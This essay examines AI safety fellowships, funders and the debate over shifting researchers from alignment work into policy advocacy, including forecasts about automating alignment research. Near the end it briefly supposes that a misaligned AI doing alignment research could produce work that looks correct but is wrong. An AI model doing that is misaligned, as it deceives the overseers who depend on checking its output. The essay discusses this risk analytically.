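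MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors in Berkeley and London. Its *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists seven tracks for winter 2027. Most alignment research falls under Empirical, which covers machine-learning experiments, or Theory. Policy and Governance is a separate track, as is Strategy and Forecasting. The others are Biosecurity, Systems Security, and Founding and Field-Building. MATS introduced the biosecurity and founding tracks in autumn 2026 (MATS, 2026).

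MATS puts "the technical systems that make governance enforceable" under Policy and Governance, but puts the physical verification of AI hardware under Systems Security. A project on checking what a data centre's chips are doing could fit either track, and one pair of mentors, Mauricio Baker and Anjay Friedman, takes fellows in both. Another mentor is listed under policy, strategy and founding. Governance therefore shares mentors with hardware security and forecasting, but nobody on the page mentors in both the policy track and either of the two alignment tracks.

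MATS pays fellows in every track the same stipend, $6,400 a month. It also gives each fellow a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month in technical tracks and up to $8,000 in non-technical ones. The difference is reasonable on average, since legal analysis needs little computing. But if MATS treats Policy and Governance as non-technical, a fellow who tests chip verification in that track could get half the computing budget of someone doing the same work in Systems Security.

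### Separate and shared funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety, according to the April hiring review. It runs a technical AI safety team and handles governance through a separate call for proposals. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, due in January 2026, covered law, policy, international coordination and strategic analysis. It also covered technical AI governance, so an engineer who wants to build an auditing tool has to work out which programme to approach.

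Some of what the foundation wants doesn't fit neatly into either programme. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says the foundation never receives promising applications for most of the activities that would help. Its examples include policy advice in neglected countries, software for protecting AI models from theft, and better model specifications, which set out how a company wants its model to behave. Writing a good specification takes both knowledge of how training works and a view on whose wishes the model should put first.

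In August 2026 EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund, which covers technical safety and governance together. Its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund, had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million and averaging a little over $40,000. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF*, the old managers had decided to step back, and they closed the fund because donors had trusted them personally. The new fund started with about $1 million and one full-time head, who was hiring a colleague to help choose grants. Most grants will go to new projects, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives a typical size of $10,000 to $150,000. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* lists the fund as open to donations but not yet evaluated by Giving What We Can.

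A shared fund can compare proposals across the whole field. Suppose two separate programmes can each afford two grants. The technical programme has proposals worth 9, 8 and 7 points, and the governance programme has proposals worth 6, 4 and 2. Separately they would fund work worth 27 points, but a single programme with four grants would fund the best four proposals, worth 30. Sharing a programme also helps people move between technical and governance work. MATS applicants can apply to several tracks at once, so a programmer who is curious about policy doesn't have to choose one field before any mentor has seen her work.

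Measures of success that suit technical research often don't suit governance work. MATS advertises more than 215 publications and an organisational h-index of 59, a score based on how often other papers cite its work. These are sensible measures for interpretability research but poor measures of what someone achieved in a year spent persuading officials to require incident reports. One governance grantmaker doubted that experience of advocacy teaches people what works, because results come slowly and advocates disagree about which of their actions helped.

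A funding rule that makes sense for research can be wrong for advocacy. Funders usually have good reason to turn down a study that someone else is already doing. But in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie argues that advocacy needs repetition, because officials take an idea more seriously when several people bring it to them independently. He cites a study of ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best-tested ways of changing minds, which shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and a single meeting with a busy minister's adviser is unlikely to do better.

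A large foundation can have specialists rank technical and governance proposals separately, then have someone senior divide the money between the two lists. That person still has to compare two different kinds of work, but only once, and doesn't have to judge whether an experiment is sound. A fund with two grantmakers would need outside advisers to do the same.

### Segerie's case for advocacy

Segerie tells readers to discount his view because his think tank does the kind of work he wants people to fund. He bases his argument on the claim that companies already know of many safety measures they don't use. SaferAI, which rates how companies manage risk, gave its best score, 35 per cent, to Anthropic. A company that combined the best practices of all the others would have scored 59 per cent. Segerie also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who thinks about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the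 danger, but has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or willingness to adopt.

If companies won't act by themselves, governments have to make them, but Segerie estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He wants to move them from knowing that serious people are worried, to being convinced themselves, to pushing for safety even when it requires some personal sacrifice. Industry meets with policymakers far more often. Of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. He therefore concludes that an extra hour of advocacy now does more good than an extra hour of research.

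The 59 per cent score partly undercuts Segerie's argument, since it suggests that a company that adopted all current practices would still fall far short of full marks. A reader similarly doubted that existing best practices were enough. Segerie replied that he was talking about present and near-future systems, and agreed that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. He added that measures such as incident reports and outside testing would also help people find out when current methods had stopped working. This is a good answer for those two measures but a weaker one for the tests themselves, because another reader expected systems that keep learning after release to make many of today's tests useless, and Segerie agreed that they probably would.

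US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, according to a 2025 estimate by the director of the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington that had failed to win funding from most of the field's large donors. He went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages, sorted people mainly by job title, and counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates. He left out government employees and his own staff of ten. Counting all ten as advocates would have lowered the ratio to 3.1. Researchers also do some advocacy, and when he allowed for that, the ratio was nearly three to one. He didn't publish the list of names, so outsiders can't easily check how he sorted them.

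The estimate also leaves out everyone who works on technical alignment. It can support moving governance researchers into advocacy, and so is relevant to Segerie's goal of one advocate, or even three, for each researcher in US governance. It doesn't show that alignment researchers should leave their field, or that "research" in general matters less now, as a broader reading of his title would suggest.

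The director justified the change by comparing research to surveying on a building site, where one surveyor is a great help to 1,000 builders but five can't do much for one carpenter. The comparison holds if the researchers' papers help only through advocates. It is less convincing for research that officials commission or read themselves, or for tools that an inspector could use.

Advocates also need research. A policy advocate who agreed with Segerie described a Social Change Lab trial in which about 3,500 people read about different harms from AI. Extinction resonated least of the eleven harms, and reading about AI-enabled warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. An organisation that hired ten more advocates without knowing this might have given them the wrong message.

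### Who should move?

Even if political will is the bottleneck, some researchers may do more good by staying in alignment research. Suppose one researcher could produce 10 units of alignment research or 4 units of policy work in a year, and another could produce 5 units of alignment research or 4 of policy work. If policy is so neglected that a unit of it is worth twice as much as a unit of alignment research, the first researcher does more good by staying (10 against 8), while the second does more by moving (8 against 5). So when the field's greatest need changes, the people who should switch are those who would give up the least by doing so. One of Segerie's readers reached a similar conclusion, suggesting that a decent share of researchers below the top tier should switch if they have some talent for advocacy and a chance to use it.

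Segerie thinks less talent is needed than people assume, and says technical people often do very well in advocacy organisations, especially when they work with colleagues who know the institutions. The director behind the 3.6 figure was less optimistic. He thought the best advocates enjoy meeting strangers and quickly sense what they are feeling. In his view, people who chose years of solitary reading and writing rarely have those traits.

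One argument for starting in technical work is that it keeps more options open for someone who hasn't chosen yet. A participant in an older forum discussion thought it might be easier to take a first job in technical research and move to policy later than to do the reverse. A policy specialist replied that technical credentials help only sometimes, and that the ones that do are usually formal, such as a graduate degree in computer science. Three months of private study wouldn't help and might leave an odd gap on a CV. Even a machine-learning doctorate doesn't remove other barriers to government work. Some jobs require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and many require living in Washington or Brussels.

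The argument is still probably right about degrees, because an official can more easily learn on the job how a legislature works than how to do advanced mathematics. But keeping an option open is worth less when there is little time to use it. Half the survey's respondents expected at least an even chance of AGI by 2033. A student who believes that and spends five years on a doctorate before moving to policy would have about two years to influence policy before 2033.

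Participants in the same discussion disagreed more deeply about whether policy people would be needed at all once researchers had solved alignment. According to one participant, a speaker sceptical of policy thought that people at the leading companies don't want to die, so they would simply adopt a proven solution. The policy specialist answered that this assumes everyone can see the danger, trusts the solution and has time to discuss it. A government racing a rival during a war might meet none of those conditions.

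### If AI does the alignment research

Segerie expects his argument to become stronger with time. He says AI will speed up technical safety research and even policy analysis, but by default it won't speed up agreement between people. If he is right, researchers' time will become less valuable relative to advocates' time.

Work differs in how easily AI can take it over. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Africa (2026) divides alignment research into four kinds. He thinks a task is easier to automate when people can specify it clearly, check the result with little effort and learn quickly whether an attempt worked. He also thinks that plenty of training data helps, and that tasks combining several subjects are harder to automate.

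| Kind of work | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a clear specification | Running standard tests on a new model | AI does nearly all of it within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work in one subject | Designing a test for a new capability | AI may handle week-long experimental tasks by mid-2027 |
| Turning a vague worry into a precise question | Defining deception well enough to test for it | People work perhaps twice as fast; no sudden change within 18 months |
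| Strategic judgement | Deciding which line of research to pursue | The last to go |

Africa concludes that funders should stop paying for the ability to carry out experiments and look instead for people with good judgement about which questions matter. Suppose a project now takes six months of running experiments and four months of working out what to ask. If AI makes the experiments ten times faster and the thinking twice as fast, the project takes 2.6 months, and the share spent on thinking rises from 40 to 77 per cent. On these assumptions, an experienced researcher could complete almost four projects in the time one takes now, so automation gives her a reason to stay in alignment.

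Some of Africa's own evidence suggests that his forecasts could be too cautious. He expected mathematical work to lag 6 to 12 months behind machine-learning experiments, partly because of models' scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. But by his figures, the best score on its hardest tier had risen from about 10 per cent to 37.5 per cent in a few months, so the lag may be shorter. He admits he has hardly any measurements for the work of turning vague worries into precise questions, and he warns that a better way of checking claims about alignment could suddenly make that work easier to automate too.

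Researchers also disagree about how far to trust automated alignment research. In memos for the February summit, some treated it as a real strategy, while others asked how it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. If the system doing the research is misaligned, it may produce work that looks right but is wrong, and alignment researchers are the people best able to notice. A company that moved most of them to policy because its models had become productive would lose them just when it had the most output to check.

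Some governance jobs are also vulnerable to automation. AI can increasingly summarise regulations or compare the laws of 20 countries, as Segerie accepts. It is much harder to replace someone who has known a minister's adviser for years and whom the adviser calls when an AI system causes an accident. A junior alignment engineer who moves into desk research on policy may therefore face the same risk of being replaced by AI.

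Some of the tasks that Africa expects AI to take over last draw on both fields. One is judging what a safety case about a scheming model would have to show, and he thinks strategic judgement in general requires both institutional and technical knowledge. People have usually acquired such judgement by first doing simpler work under someone experienced. If AI takes over the simpler work, fellowships will have to teach judgement another way, and their greatest shortage is already of experienced mentors.
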